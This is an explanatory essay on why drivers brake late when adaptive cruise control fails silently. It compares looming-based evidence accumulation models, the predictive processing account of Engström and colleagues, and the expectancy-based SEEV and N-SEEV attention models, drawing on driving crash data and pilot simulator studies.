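# Why People Notice Unexpected Automation Failures Late: Predictive Processing and Expectancy Accounts

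## Silent failures, takeover requests and the delay to be explained

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a car at a set speed and slows it to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. A driver might follow a van along a motorway with ACC on, and each time the van brakes, the car slows by itself. Then the van brakes again and the car does not slow, and no chime or warning light comes on. The driver is watching the road and eventually brakes, but drivers in this situation brake later on average than those who have been doing the braking themselves.

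Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, have offered several explanations for this lateness. Many of them say that drivers notice late because they have repeatedly seen the automation work and do not expect it to fail. The most ambitious theory of this kind is predictive processing, which holds that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and acts on the errors in those predictions. Older work models how expectancy affects where people look. Comparing these theories with their rivals requires knowing what went wrong with the automation, what the driver was supposed to do about it, and what "late" means.

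### Failures, limitations and requests

In a silent failure, automation stops doing its job without any signal. The van case is one example, and *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes another from a real road. In October 2022, a car with its driving assistance switched on took a curved ramp off a highway without slowing down. The assistance then switched off without warning, and the driver took evasive action only just before the car hit the guardrail.

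In a system limitation, the automation works as intended but meets a situation it wasn't built to handle. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, studied such a limitation on a test track. They told 76 drivers beforehand that the system had limits, for example with objects in the lane, and that they had to step in when needed. After 30 minutes of smooth driving, the car ahead pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary object about three seconds away. The automation neither braked nor warned the driver. Some of the drivers who crashed had not put their hands on the wheel.

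Technical standards distinguish failures from limitations more clearly than drivers can. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the standard vocabulary, does not count a brief lapse as a system failure if it stems from the design of a driver-support feature. But drivers often don't know the design. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which investigates two fatal crashes from 2024, gives a good example. It reports that Ford designed the ACC in the cars involved not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because the company was concerned about false alarms and sudden braking without cause. The owner's manual warns about ACC's limits in general but does not mention this one. A driver who doesn't know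 about it can't tell whether a car that fails to slow is malfunctioning or working as designed.

(Neither crash is a clean case of a watchful driver reacting late. The NTSB concluded that the vehicle's infotainment system had distracted one driver, and that the other was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone.)

Experiments on limitations can also help us understand silent failures. However, a briefing about a limitation gives drivers some reason to expect trouble, and they get no such briefing before a malfunction.

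A takeover request is a signal from the automation for the driver to resume control, and a handover that begins with one is an alerted handover. Whether the driver can count on a request depends on the level of automation, which SAE International grades from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). ACC by itself is Level 1 because it controls speed but not steering. A Level 2 system controls both, but the driver must watch and step in when needed. "Supervised automation" here means a Level 2 system.

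At both Level 1 and Level 2, the driver has to monitor the road and the automation, correct the automation when it acts inappropriately, and do any driving it doesn't do, all without waiting for an alert. SAE International still classes someone who neglects these duties as the driver.

At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task in the conditions it was built for, and the person in the driver's seat no longer has to monitor the road. They must still be receptive, which means noticing a takeover request, or an obvious fault such as a burst tyre, and then taking over. SAE International illustrates the difference between monitoring and being receptive with a fire alarm, which people can hear and respond to without having monitored it. A Level 3 system must also be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues the request. When a Level 2 system fails silently, the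 driver gets no takeover request and no extra seconds of automated driving.

### Why the delay is puzzling

In the simulator study *How do drivers respond to silent automation failures?*, by Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, drivers braked later when adaptive cruise control (ACC) failed silently than when they used plain cruise control (CC), which holds speed and never brakes for the vehicle ahead. They were slower even though the automation had taken over most of the physical work and left them little to do except watch for the moment when it needed help. Both systems leave the right foot idle, so foot position is not an obvious explanation. The main difference is that drivers with CC know they must do all the braking themselves.

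### Why a single reaction time is a poor description

The usual measure of lateness is brake reaction time, the time from the start of an event, such as the lead vehicle braking, to the driver's first braking response. Green's much-cited 2000 review more or less treated this as a property of people, giving typical values of 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for events that drivers fully anticipate, 1.25 seconds for common but unexpected ones such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for real surprises.

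Reaction times vary a great deal with the scenario, even when every driver is equally surprised. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues collected five simulator studies of manual driving in which a lead vehicle braked unexpectedly. The average brake reaction time was 1.04 seconds in one study and 3.32 seconds in another. In the first, drivers followed 1.3 seconds behind a vehicle that was suddenly travelling much more slowly than they were. In the second, the gap was 5 seconds. The studies differed in other ways (the first simulated a car and the second a truck), but drivers in the second probably reacted later because their situation took longer to become dangerous, not because they were slower to process it.

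It can also be unclear when to start timing a response. As Liu, Engström and Markkula note in *Automated Brake Onset Detection in Naturalistic Driving Data*, a response time requires both a stimulus onset and a response onset. In *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) examined recordings of real rear-end crashes and near-crashes and found that brake lights, seemingly the natural stimulus, explained little. In 59% of the events they analysed for brake timing, the lead vehicle's brake lights were on the whole time, and in another 7% they never came on. In the remaining third, drivers more often than not braked over a second after the lights came on, and sometimes five or six seconds after, so it is hard to call their braking a reaction to the lights.

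Automation makes it even less clear when to start timing the driver's response. A working ACC also lets the gap shrink a little before it slows the car, so for a moment after the van brakes, a failed system and a working one look the same to the driver. A response time measured from when the van brakes therefore includes time when the driver could not yet have known that anything was wrong. Comparing ACC with CC is still a fair test of whether drivers brake later, because timing starts at the same point for both, but we can't tell from it how much of the extra time an ideal supervisor would also have needed.

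### Looming

A better description starts from what the driver can see. As a car closes in on the vehicle ahead, the image of that vehicle on the driver's eye grows, and researchers call this growth looming. Let θ be the optical angle, meaning the angle that the vehicle ahead takes up in the driver's view, and let θ̇ be the rate at which that angle grows. Then

τ = θ / θ̇

Tau estimates the time to collision, in seconds, if the closing speed stayed the same. Its inverse, 1/τ = θ̇ / θ, increases with the danger, which makes it the more convenient measure of urgency.

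Inverse tau is approximately the closing speed divided by the gap. A vehicle of width W at distance D takes up a visual angle of roughly W/D, and if the gap closes at speed v, that angle grows at roughly Wv/D². Dividing the growth rate by the angle cancels the width and leaves v/D. A car 40 metres behind another and closing at 8 metres per second has an inverse tau of 0.2 per second, so at that speed it would collide in five seconds.

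If both vehicles are travelling at 100 km/h, 2.5 seconds (about 69 metres) apart, and the van brakes at 3.5 m/s² while the car keeps its speed, the car hits the van after 6.3 seconds. Inverse tau is only about 0.05 per second after one second and 0.11 after two, but it reaches 0.20 after three, 0.34 after four and 0.68 after five, so most of the visual evidence arrives in the second half of the event.

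Drivers' braking follows this curve fairly closely. Markkula and colleagues started with 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, trucks and buses, and found that an inverse tau of about 0.2 per second marked a turning point. Drivers who looked back at the road after looming had passed that level braked 0.42 seconds later on average, and 141 of 142 did so within a second. Among drivers who had their eyes on the road as the threat grew, 80 of 122 braked within a second of looming reaching 0.2, while 20 braked earlier and 22 later. On this reading, an apparently slow reaction to brake lights is often a fairly fast reaction to looming that built up afterwards.

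The sample may be biased, because drivers who braked early may have avoided trouble so easily that nobody recorded a near-crash. Markkula and colleagues accept that this could distort their figures somewhat, but they doubt that it creates the pattern, because selection could explain why few drivers in the sample braked before 0.2 but not why so many braked just after it. They also used the timing pattern from the real crashes to predict average brake reaction times in four simulator studies, where this kind of selection cannot occur, and it explained 73% of the variation. I think this second reply is stronger, though it rests on only four averages.

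### Evidence accumulation

A simple rule such as "brake when inverse tau reaches 0.2" fits the averages. It doesn't explain why drivers who are watching the same sort of threat differ so much, or why drivers who look up late respond faster when the threat is greater. Models of evidence accumulation can explain both. They come from laboratory research on simple decisions, and the idea is that the brain adds up noisy evidence over time and starts a response when the total reaches a threshold. Svärd, Markkula and colleagues (2017), in *A quantitative driver model of pre-crash brake onset and control*, applied the idea to emergency braking. In general form their equation is

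dA/dt = k × evidence − m + noise

A is the running total, and dA/dt is how fast it is changing at a given moment. The driver begins to brake when A reaches 1. (The choice of 1 is only a convention, because rescaling the other terms would have the same effect as moving the threshold.)

The evidence is looming, measured as inverse tau. The version by Svärd and colleagues counts only looming that differs from what the driver predicted. The gain, k, sets how much each unit of evidence adds to the total. A driver with a high gain needs less looming, or less time, before braking.

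The term m stands for everything other than looming that bears on whether to brake. If the vehicle ahead signals that it is about to leave the lane, that is evidence against braking, so m goes up and the total grows more slowly. Brake lights lower m. The noise is random variation that averages zero, so the same driver can respond to the same scene at different moments.

Inverse tau is closing speed divided by gap, so adding it up over time gives the natural logarithm of the starting gap divided by the current gap. If m and the noise are zero and the total starts at zero when the van brakes, A is k times that logarithm. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that k = 2.7 best fitted the five simulator studies of manual driving and accounted for 77% of the variation in their averages. With this gain, A reaches 1 when the gap has shrunk to about 69% of its original length. In the van example,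 that happens 3.5 seconds after the van starts to brake. It happens after 3.1 seconds if the van brakes harder, at 4.5 m/s², and after 4.1 seconds if it brakes more gently, at 2.5 m/s². The "reaction time" therefore varies by a full second across the three cases, even though the driver is the same.

If the gain is halved and the van again brakes at 3.5 m/s², the driver brakes after about 4.6 seconds, which leaves 1.7 seconds before impact instead of 2.8. These figures are only illustrations, since real drivers in the simulator braked sooner than the model predicted before refitting.

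The equation also accounts for the scatter in the real crashes. Early on, looming is too weak to accumulate. The total then grows slowly and noise matters a lot, so some drivers brake and others don't. Near the end, looming is so strong that the total quickly passes the threshold, and anyone who is looking responds almost at once.

### The competing answers

A supervising driver could therefore brake late for several reasons, and more than one may apply in the same event. The driver may not have predicted the failure, and may have mistaken the first few seconds of looming for the looming that ordinarily occurs before ACC slows the car. The driver may not have been looking at the road while the evidence was building up. Monitoring a machine that rarely needs help may also lower arousal, and with it the gain, so that the same evidence takes longer to have an effect. Or the signal may have been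 weak, because a distant, slowly closing vehicle produces so little looming that even an alert driver with no faith in the automation would need time to notice it.

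## The predictive processing account of driver response

Predictive processing starts with what the driver expected before anything happened, whereas theories of reaction time usually start with a stimulus, such as a brake light, and explain how long the driver takes to process it. Engström, Bärgman and colleagues applied the idea to driving in *Great expectations* (2017), which they describe as the first attempt to use predictive processing in applied human factors research.

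The predictive processing account of driver response draws mainly on the work of the philosopher Andy Clark and the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Clark uses "predictive processing" as an umbrella term for several theories that treat the brain as a prediction device. Friston developed the most general of these theories, along with its mathematics.

Clark and Friston hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the actual input mainly to check those predictions. The predictions come from a generative model, the brain's learned model of how states of the world produce sensory input. A driver's generative model includes, for example, that a braking vehicle ahead produces looming. The central claim is that people perceive and act on prediction errors, the differences between predicted and actual input, rather than on the raw input. On the traditional view, information instead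 flows one way, from the senses through interpretation to action.

Friston derives this from a broader principle. An organism survives only in a narrow range of states (a fish has to stay in water), so it must avoid outcomes that are improbable for a creature of its kind. The surprise of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability under the organism's model. Friston argues that an organism can't calculate surprise directly but can calculate free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than surprise. Keeping free energy low therefore keeps surprise low. Under some simplifying assumptions, minimising free energy amounts to minimising prediction error, and Engström and colleagues use that simpler version.

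### Cancelling errors by perceiving or acting

When a driver follows another vehicle at a steady gap on an otherwise empty motorway, the driver's model predicts no looming. If the vehicle ahead slows down, looming appears and creates a prediction error. The driver can cancel the error by revising the prediction, which means accepting that the gap is closing, or by braking, which stops the looming and makes the original prediction true again. Friston's term "active inference" covers both perception (revising the prediction) and action (braking).

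The theory applies to muscles too. A driver about to brake predicts the feeling of a foot pressing the pedal. The foot hasn't moved yet, so there is a prediction error, and reflexes in the spinal cord cancel it by moving the foot. Engström and colleagues use this to explain countersteering, a known problem in which drivers tend to turn the wheel back when a safety system steers in an emergency. On this account, the system stretches their arm muscles when the drivers predicted no stretch, and a reflex cancels the error. Engström and colleagues suggest that the steering should build up gradually, and that the system should also steer in less critical situations so that drivers learn to predict it.

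Lower levels of the generative model predict sensory details such as looming, and higher levels predict how a situation will unfold. Suppose a driver is in a right-turn-only lane without realising it and drives straight on at a green light. Other drivers honk. The driver's low-level predictions don't account for the noise, so the error passes upward until the driver concludes that being in the wrong lane explains it better. Higher levels also shape the predictions below them, so a driver who believes that ACC is responding to the vehicle ahead will expect to see different things from one who believes they are responding to it themselves.

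### Weighting errors by precision

In predictive processing, the brain weights each prediction error by its precision, the inverse of its variance, so more reliable errors have more influence. In fog, for example, a driver does better to steer by the lane markings close to the car than by the faint curve of the road in the distance.

The mathematics is simple if the prediction follows a bell curve. Let μ be the predicted input, σ² the variance of the prediction and x the actual input. Then

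surprise = (x − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

The first term contains the error divided by the variance, so the same error counts for more when the prediction was more precise. If looming differs from the prediction by 0.1 per second, the first term is 0.5 when σ is 0.1 and 12.5 when σ is 0.02. Engström and colleagues compare this to a t-test, which divides the difference between two groups by a measure of how much the data vary.

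Clark (2013), in *The many faces of precision*, describes this weighting as "upping the gain" on selected groups of error-signaling cells. Precision can refer to the prediction or to the sensory signal, and the brain has to track the two kinds of precision separately, according to *Bayesian theories of consciousness*. Engström and colleagues often attribute late responses to overly precise predictions, although by the formula above a precise prediction should give an error more weight.

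Precision also affects whether people act straight away or check first. Someone leaving a familiar room in the dark can walk directly to the door, but in an unfamiliar room they would feel their way along the wall. Feeling along the wall is an epistemic action, meaning one that reduces uncertainty, and so is a driver's look in the mirror before overtaking.

### Tuning the model by exposure

Predictions improve with experience. A novice driver's predictions are crude and produce large errors, and each error slightly adjusts the driver's internal model. Patterns that occur often and consistently eventually lead to precise predictions and automatic behaviour. Lane keeping becomes automatic because lane markings are consistent on almost every trip. Experienced drivers typically keep their lane as well during a demanding mental task as without one.

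In Friston's version, learning minimises the model's complexity as well as its errors, so people form the simplest model that works. This is a drawback for anyone supervising automation, because a simple model built from hundreds of successful braking events will contain very little about failure.

### When drivers expect looming

If a vehicle ahead brakes without warning, the driver has predicted no looming, so the prediction error equals the looming itself. Engström and colleagues accept that in this case their account adds nothing to older theories about when the driver will start to brake. It adds something only when the driver already expects some looming.

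The account's main example comes from a real near-crash. A driver approaches a truck that is about to leave the road. The truck's image grows quickly, but the driver doesn't slow down, presumably because trucks in this position have always been off the road in time. For illustration, a car closing at 10 metres per second on a truck 50 metres ahead has an inverse tau (closing speed divided by distance) of 0.2 per second, which is about the level at which many drivers in the crash recordings studied by Markkula and colleagues began to brake. A driver who predicted 0.2 has no error to act on. This time, another vehicle blocks the truck, and it stops partway through its exit. The driver has an error to react to only when the truck's image keeps growing for longer than predicted.

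Engström and colleagues found a similar pattern in three of 30 heavy-vehicle crashes. In each, the driver entered a motorway on-ramp with a stopped vehicle ahead and kept up speed to merge. Dense traffic then made merging impossible, and by then it was too late to stop.

Engström and colleagues think these drivers responded normally to a situation they had misjudged, although an analyst who timed them from the first strong looming would call them slow and might blame distraction. Their explanation is plausible, but a recording can't show what a driver predicted, and a driver who was daydreaming might have behaved the same way. Three crashes are also little evidence of how common the pattern is. Engström and colleagues call for a larger analysis, which could check whether drivers brake soon after the moment when the truck should have been gone. If they were merely distracted, their braking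 should have no particular connection to that moment.

### What drivers learn from working ACC

Drivers using ACC learn to expect some looming, because even a working system lets the gap shrink a little before slowing the car. After enough repetitions, the driver's model predicts both the looming and the deceleration that follows. If ACC then fails silently, the driver reacts only once the sensory input departs from this pattern.

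Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues turned the visual part of this idea into an equation:

prediction error = actual inverse tau − predicted inverse tau

They assumed that drivers predict exactly the looming that a working ACC would have produced, and they fed the error into the evidence accumulation model. With CC, where the driver predicts no looming, the running total depends on how far the gap has shrunk from its original length. With ACC, if the noise and all other evidence are again zero, the total becomes

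A = k × ln(predicted gap / actual gap)

The driver now compares the actual gap with the gap a working ACC would have left. With the same gain as before (k = 2.7), braking starts when the actual gap is about 69% of the predicted gap.

In the earlier example of the van braking at 3.5 m/s², a driver brakes after 3.5 seconds if they predict no looming. If the driver is instead used to an ACC that starts braking one second after the vehicle ahead, and just as hard, they brake after 4.2 seconds. By then the gap is 39 metres, whereas a working system would have left 57, and the driver has 2.1 seconds before impact instead of 2.8. If the ACC normally waits two seconds, the driver brakes after 4.8 seconds. If it normally responds at once and keeps the gap constant, the driver has no looming to expect, and the extra delay disappears.

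A driver can therefore respond late without being careless or overconfident. The driver in the calculation is watching the road and understands the ACC perfectly, but at first has no evidence of a failure. The theory also predicts that drivers used to a sluggish ACC will respond to a silent failure later than drivers used to a prompt one.

The equation leaves out part of the account by Engström and colleagues, in which drivers also learn to predict the feeling of deceleration. In the example, a driver should expect to feel the car slow down after one second, when there is still very little looming. If people readily notice that an expected sensation is missing, drivers with ACC could have an early clue that drivers with CC never get. Drivers in the simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues still braked later with ACC, so any such clue wasn't enough to cancel the delay. People may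 be poor at noticing absences, or the simulator may have given them too little sense of motion. Expected looming may also be the wrong explanation for the delay. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that a model in which monitoring lowers the driver's arousal, and therefore the gain, also fits their ACC data well.

### Four mismatches between model and world

Engström and colleagues use the theory to classify the ways a driver's expectations can be mistaken. A prediction has a centre (what the driver thinks will happen) and a spread (how sure the driver is), and either can be wrong.

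In the first type, the model is inaccurate and the event is fairly common. Two-way bicycle lanes spread in Sweden and Finland in the 1990s. Drivers turning right had learned over many years that hazards come from the left, so they looked left and sometimes hit cyclists coming from the right. The cyclists had the right of way and believed the drivers had seen them. The drivers were wrong and confident, a combination Engström and colleagues regard as particularly bad. A driver makes the same kind of mistake when travelling at 70 mph in a Ford and expecting its ACC to slow for a stationary vehicle, which it was designed not to do.

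A driver whose model is accurate can also encounter an improbable event, which Engström and colleagues call "bad luck". A driver who has the right of way and is going straight through an intersection has good reason to expect that nobody will pull out. In recordings of real crashes, drivers in this position often had not slowed down or scanned the intersection. The equivalent in automation is a rare technical fault in a system that the driver rightly considers reliable.

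False certainty means being right about what usually happens but too sure of it. Engström and colleagues give the example of a novice who texts while following another vehicle and thinks that vehicle is unlikely to brake when braking is fairly likely. Their automation example is a steering system that works unreliably on snow. A driver who has rarely used it on snow may be much too confident that it will work.

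False uncertainty, the opposite error, tends to make people safer. Crashes fell significantly after Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, although many people had expected an increase. The number took two years to return to its earlier level. Engström and colleagues suggest that drivers' predictions had become less precise, so they drove more cautiously until they got used to the new arrangement. The switch also came with a large publicity campaign and temporary speed limits, which could account for some of the drop. The equivalent with automation would be a new owner who checks a reliable ACC far more often than necessary. This is tiring, but it leaves the owner well placed to catch a failure.

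Bad luck and false certainty are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose an ACC fails once in every 1,000 braking events. A crash would be bad luck for a driver who has the rate right, but would involve false certainty for one who thinks it is one in a million. If each driver has seen the system work 300 times in a row, they still have little evidence about who is right, because such a run has a 74% chance of happening if the true rate is one in 1,000 and is almost certain if it is one in a million. Kujala and Lappi (2021), in *Inattention and Uncertainty in the Predictive Brain*, add that the brain can only approximate the necessary calculations, so its estimates of very rare dangers may be highly unreliable.

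More driving won't solve this problem, since a driver could easily go years without seeing a failure. Engström and colleagues therefore want the automation to show its state continuously, including how close it is to its limits. Drivers could then learn from that display the way they learn from traffic.

### Trust and monitoring

In this account, trust in automation is the precision of the driver's predictions about what the automation will do. Trust also has emotional and cultural sides, and Engström and colleagues don't claim that this definition covers all of it. Kujala and Lappi prefer to talk about uncertainty, which they find easier to define and model than trust.

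Defining trust this way explains why people stop monitoring. Looking up to check on ACC is an epistemic action, and it is worthwhile only if there is some uncertainty to remove. The amount can be measured in bits. If a driver thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that ACC isn't coping, a glance that settles the matter provides 0.47 bits of information on average. If the driver thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000, the same glance provides about 0.011 bits, roughly a fortieth as much. A message on the phone will usually offer more. (The calculation ignores how bad a missed failure would be. SEEV, an older model of where people look, treats the value of information separately from how often it is expected to change.)

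But monitoring is also how drivers find out that their trust is misplaced. Someone who rarely looks up will miss it when ACC brakes a little late, and those small errors would have made the driver more careful. The drivers in Sweden and Finland had a similar problem, since people who don't look right have few chances to learn that cyclists come from that direction.

Researchers could easily apply the label "precision" after seeing how a driver behaved, reasoning that the driver didn't look, so the prediction must have been precise. Kujala and Lappi offer a more direct way to measure uncertainty. In occlusion experiments, a visor or a blank screen blocks the driver's view, and the driver presses a button to see the road briefly. The time or distance between looks indicates how quickly the driver becomes uncertain. Kujala and Lappi expect an attentive driver to consider more ways things could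 go wrong, and so to look sooner. A large surprise should also make the driver look more often afterwards. Their proposal is mostly about manual driving, but researchers could use the same method with ACC, before and after a failure.

### What it means to be in the loop

Human factors researchers often say that automation takes people "out of the loop", but they don't agree on what the loop is. Engstrom (2017) defined it in terms of predictive processing in *What does it mean to be in the loop?*, the slides for a March 2017 talk. A driver is in the loop for a task when they are engaged in inference about it, which means generating predictions and cancelling the errors. Being in the loop is a matter of degree and doesn't require conscious effort.

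The definition applies separately to three levels of driving. The operational level is moment-to-moment control of speed and steering, the tactical level covers manoeuvres such as overtaking, and the strategic level is about the destination and route. Someone driving manually is usually in the loop at all three.

A driver using supervised automation no longer steers or brakes, but can stay in the operational loop by continuing to predict how the looming should change and checking that it does. Engström and colleagues compare this to being an alert passenger who watches both the road and the driver. A more relaxed driver might follow the general traffic situation without predicting looming, and would then be in the loop only at the tactical and strategic levels. A driver reading a newspaper is in the loop only at the strategic level.

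*The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018), which Engström co-wrote, gives a different definition, based on whether the driver physically controls the vehicle and how much the driver monitors the situation. It includes an intermediate state, "on the loop", for a driver who monitors without controlling. This definition is easier to apply, since researchers can see who is steering and record where people look. Engström's definition depends on the driver's predictions, which are much harder to measure, but it can distinguish between two drivers who are both watching the road when only one of them is predicting what the vehicle ahead should look like.

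The predictive processing account contains two explanations for late braking. A driver who is in the operational loop brakes late because they predicted some of the looming. A driver who is out of the loop has no such prediction to compare with the input and has to build one first. Engström and colleagues apply the second explanation to Level 3 automation, citing a finding that drivers need 5 to 7 seconds to resume control after a takeover request. If the first explanation is right, the delay should depend on how the ACC normally behaves, whereas if the second is right, it should depend on what the driver was doing beforehand.

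The second explanation is in some tension with the rest of the theory. Engström and colleagues say that the brain predicts all of its sensory input in every situation, while Engstrom defines being out of the loop as generating no predictions about the task. Both can probably hold if the predictions only become vague, which would fit Engstrom's view that being in the loop is a matter of degree. But then someone needs to specify how vague they must be before the driver responds late.

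Engstrom also describes two ways in which drivers leave the loop. They may stop monitoring because it no longer reduces their prediction errors, or their arousal may fall, for example after too little sleep or a long drive. He models the drop in arousal as slower evidence accumulation. So at least one of the account's main proponents doesn't think expectation explains everything.

### Older theories and untested claims

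Human factors researchers have long said that drivers have mental models of automation and that crashes can happen when those models are wrong. Engström and colleagues make this idea more specific. A mental model usually means a driver's understanding of what a system does, such as knowing that ACC has a maximum braking force. A generative model also includes what working ACC looks and feels like from the driver's seat, and drivers acquire it largely through exposure. This could help explain why some drivers in the test-track study by Pipkorn and colleagues crashed after 30 minutes of smooth driving, even though they had been briefed on the system's limits.

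Predictive processing can also be compared with Mica Endsley's influential theory of situation awareness. In that theory, situation awareness consists of perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Endsley had already written in 1995 that the main clue to a mistaken picture of the situation is new information that doesn't fit one's expectations, and had discussed how confident people are in that picture. Predictive processing makes prediction the basis of all three parts rather than just the last. It also includes action, because people can change the situation to match their expectations as well as change their expectations to match the situation. Despite these additions, Engström and colleagues describe their framework as a way of bringing existing theories together, not as a radical alternative to them.

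Most of the paper is conceptual. Engström and colleagues present no new experiment and don't measure any driver's predictions or precision. They say their account of how drivers scan intersections is purely conceptual, and they leave open whether passively monitoring automation differs from actively driving in the way their theory suggests. They also don't test their proposed remedy for countersteering, although an experiment could do so fairly directly.

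The claim about ACC was among the first to be tested quantitatively, by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues. Researchers have since built active inference models of several driving tasks, including car-following, lane keeping and, in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), collision avoidance. Engström and colleagues suggested that drivers predict their own bodily feelings, such as discomfort when a gap gets too short, and that this might account for the emotional side of trust. They did not develop the idea, and *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026), which sets out to extend existing driving models, describes emotion as still missing from them.

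## The expectancy account of visual attention

Human factors researchers explained missed signals by expectation long before they took up predictive processing. Their theory holds that people look where they expect something to change and where missing the change would matter. A driver who has seen adaptive cruise control (ACC) brake for the van ahead hundreds of times looks at the van less often. When ACC then fails, the van's image grows larger while the driver is looking at something else, and the driver can't respond by braking until they look back.

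After that, the driver can respond quickly, as drivers in the crash recordings did when they looked back at the road after looming had become strong. A driver can therefore brake late without processing anything slowly or mistaking the failure for normal operation.

### From dials to cockpits

John Senders, an American engineer and psychologist, gave the idea a mathematical form in the 1960s. He used a result from communication engineering to work out how often a person has to look at a moving needle to keep track of it. If the fastest component of a signal has a frequency of W cycles per second, known as the signal's bandwidth, about 2W evenly spaced samples per second are enough to reconstruct the whole signal. A person therefore has to look every second at a needle with a bandwidth of 0.5 cycles per second, and every ten seconds at one that moves ten times more slowly.

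Senders then recorded the eye movements of people watching several dials at once. People looked more often at the faster dials, as the theorem requires, but looked at the slow dials somewhat more than necessary and at the fast ones somewhat less. They may have checked the slow dials too often because they forgot the last reading, whereas the theorem assumes perfect memory.

Bandwidth can't be the whole story, because it ignores what the dial is connected to. People would presumably check the temperature of a reactor more often than that of the canteen fridge, even if both changed equally slowly. The SEEV model, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens and others developed for aircraft cockpits, takes this into account. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value, and it combines them in a weighted sum:

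attention to an area = s × salience − ef × effort + ex × expectancy + v × value

The small letters are weights. Salience is how much an area stands out, which depends heavily on its contrast with the background. Effort is how hard it is to move attention there, which increases with the distance between displays. Expectancy is Senders's bandwidth, or how often the area is expected to change. Value is the priority of the task the area serves, multiplied by how relevant events in that area are to the task. The road ahead has a high value for a driver because avoiding a crash is a high priority and events on the road are highly relevant to it.

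In the computer version of SEEV, a simulated eye moves around the cockpit and lands more often on areas with high scores. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) report in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* that SEEV predicted more than 90% of the variation in how pilots divided their looking time in three studies of general aviation (roughly, private flying), and 75% in the automated cockpit of a Boeing 747.

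SEEV has a counterpart in the predictive processing view of glances as epistemic actions, but it is not straightforward to apply to ACC. The road changes just as often with ACC on as with ACC off, so the road's bandwidth gives drivers no reason to look away. ACC instead reduces how often the driver has to respond to the road. A researcher could represent this as lower relevance, since ACC now does the braking, or as a low expectancy of one particular event, a failure to brake, although the original model does not represent particular events.

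### Adding an event to notice

Expectation can slow people down even when their eyes are in the right place. In laboratory tasks where people choose between responses, a regularity known as the Hick-Hyman law holds approximately:

response time = a + b × log₂(1/p)

Here p is the probability of the signal, and a and b are constants. Each halving of the probability adds the same amount of time. The logarithm of 1/p is Friston's surprise, measured in bits. Wickens and colleagues accept that people are slower to notice, diagnose and respond to rare events, but they think the greater danger is that people don't notice them at all. Their example is an airliner that crashed in the Florida Everglades after the crew didn't notice that the autopilot had accidentally disengaged, and then missed an alert that the aircraft was too low.

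N-SEEV, where the N stands for noticing, is meant to predict such misses. SEEV's simulated eye scans the cockpit as usual, and then an event occurs, such as a warning light coming on. The event has its own salience, expectancy and value. The eye makes two fixations a second, which are pauses in which it takes in detail. Because the eye is in a different place when the event occurs in each run, the time it takes to reach the event varies. If the eye hasn't landed on the event within 7.5 seconds, the model counts the event as missed.

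Wickens and colleagues admit that their only firm basis for choosing 7.5 seconds was that it fitted the data best. The figure is at least plausible. *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction* (Sebok and Wickens, 2017) cites research on change blindness, the failure to notice visible changes. This research suggests that people who don't spot a change within 5 to 10 seconds tend to miss it altogether.

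At two fixations a second, a person makes 15 fixations in 7.5 seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that each fixation has the same independent chance of landing on the event. If that chance is 5%, the probability of missing the event is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. If it is 10%, the probability is 0.90¹⁵, or 21%. A modest change in where people look can therefore more than halve the number of events they miss.

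Real fixations aren't independent. A driver reading a message looks away for several seconds at a time, so a run of misses is more likely than the calculation implies. Drivers may also have less time than pilots. In the earlier example, the car hits the braking van after 6.3 seconds, which leaves time for about 12 fixations, and the last few come too late to help.

### What pilots missed

To test N-SEEV, Wickens and colleagues searched for flight simulator studies in which something unexpected happened. They found 34, of which 25 gave miss rates they could sort by type of event and display. The events included another aircraft on the runway, a radio tower near the flight path and a warning light on the instrument panel. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a companion paper by Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), stresses that all the events were clearly visible, but pilots still missed 32% of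 them.

The researchers pooled the studies by adding up events, so larger studies counted for more. If pilots missed 1 of 5 events in one study and 30 of 50 in another, the pooled miss rate was 31 of 55. The researchers called the first unexpected event a pilot faced a "black swan" and later ones "gray swans".

Pilots missed 50% of the events outside the window that were the first surprise of their kind in the experiment, and 23% of those that came later. This is an example of the first-failure effect, in which people respond less well to a first failure than to later ones. The two figures are close to those in the fixation example, so roughly doubling the chance that each fixation lands in the right place would be enough to produce the effect.

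Expectancy made no difference for events inside the cockpit, where pilots missed 41% of both first and later events. Wickens and colleagues found this somewhat surprising and suspected that other differences between the studies had cancelled out the effect. Hooey and colleagues suggest instead that pilots' expectations came from real flying, where trouble on the instrument panel is much more common than an obstacle outside, so even the first cockpit event did not truly surprise them. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't account for why experiencing one cockpit event didn't help pilots notice the next. It also means that the number of failures in an experiment is an unreliable measure of what people expect.

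The result for events outside the window also has a confound. Some pilots flew with a "highway in the sky", a cockpit display that draws the planned route as a path through the air and tends to hold the pilot's gaze. Pilots using it missed 55% of first events outside the window, compared with 33% for pilots without it, and it was more common in the studies of first events than in those of later ones. If we leave out the first events flown with the display, the gap between first events (50% missed) and later events (23%) shrinks from 27 percentage points to 10. The true gap may be larger than 10 points, because some of the later events may also have involved the display. Expectancy probably matters here, but by less than the original gap suggests.

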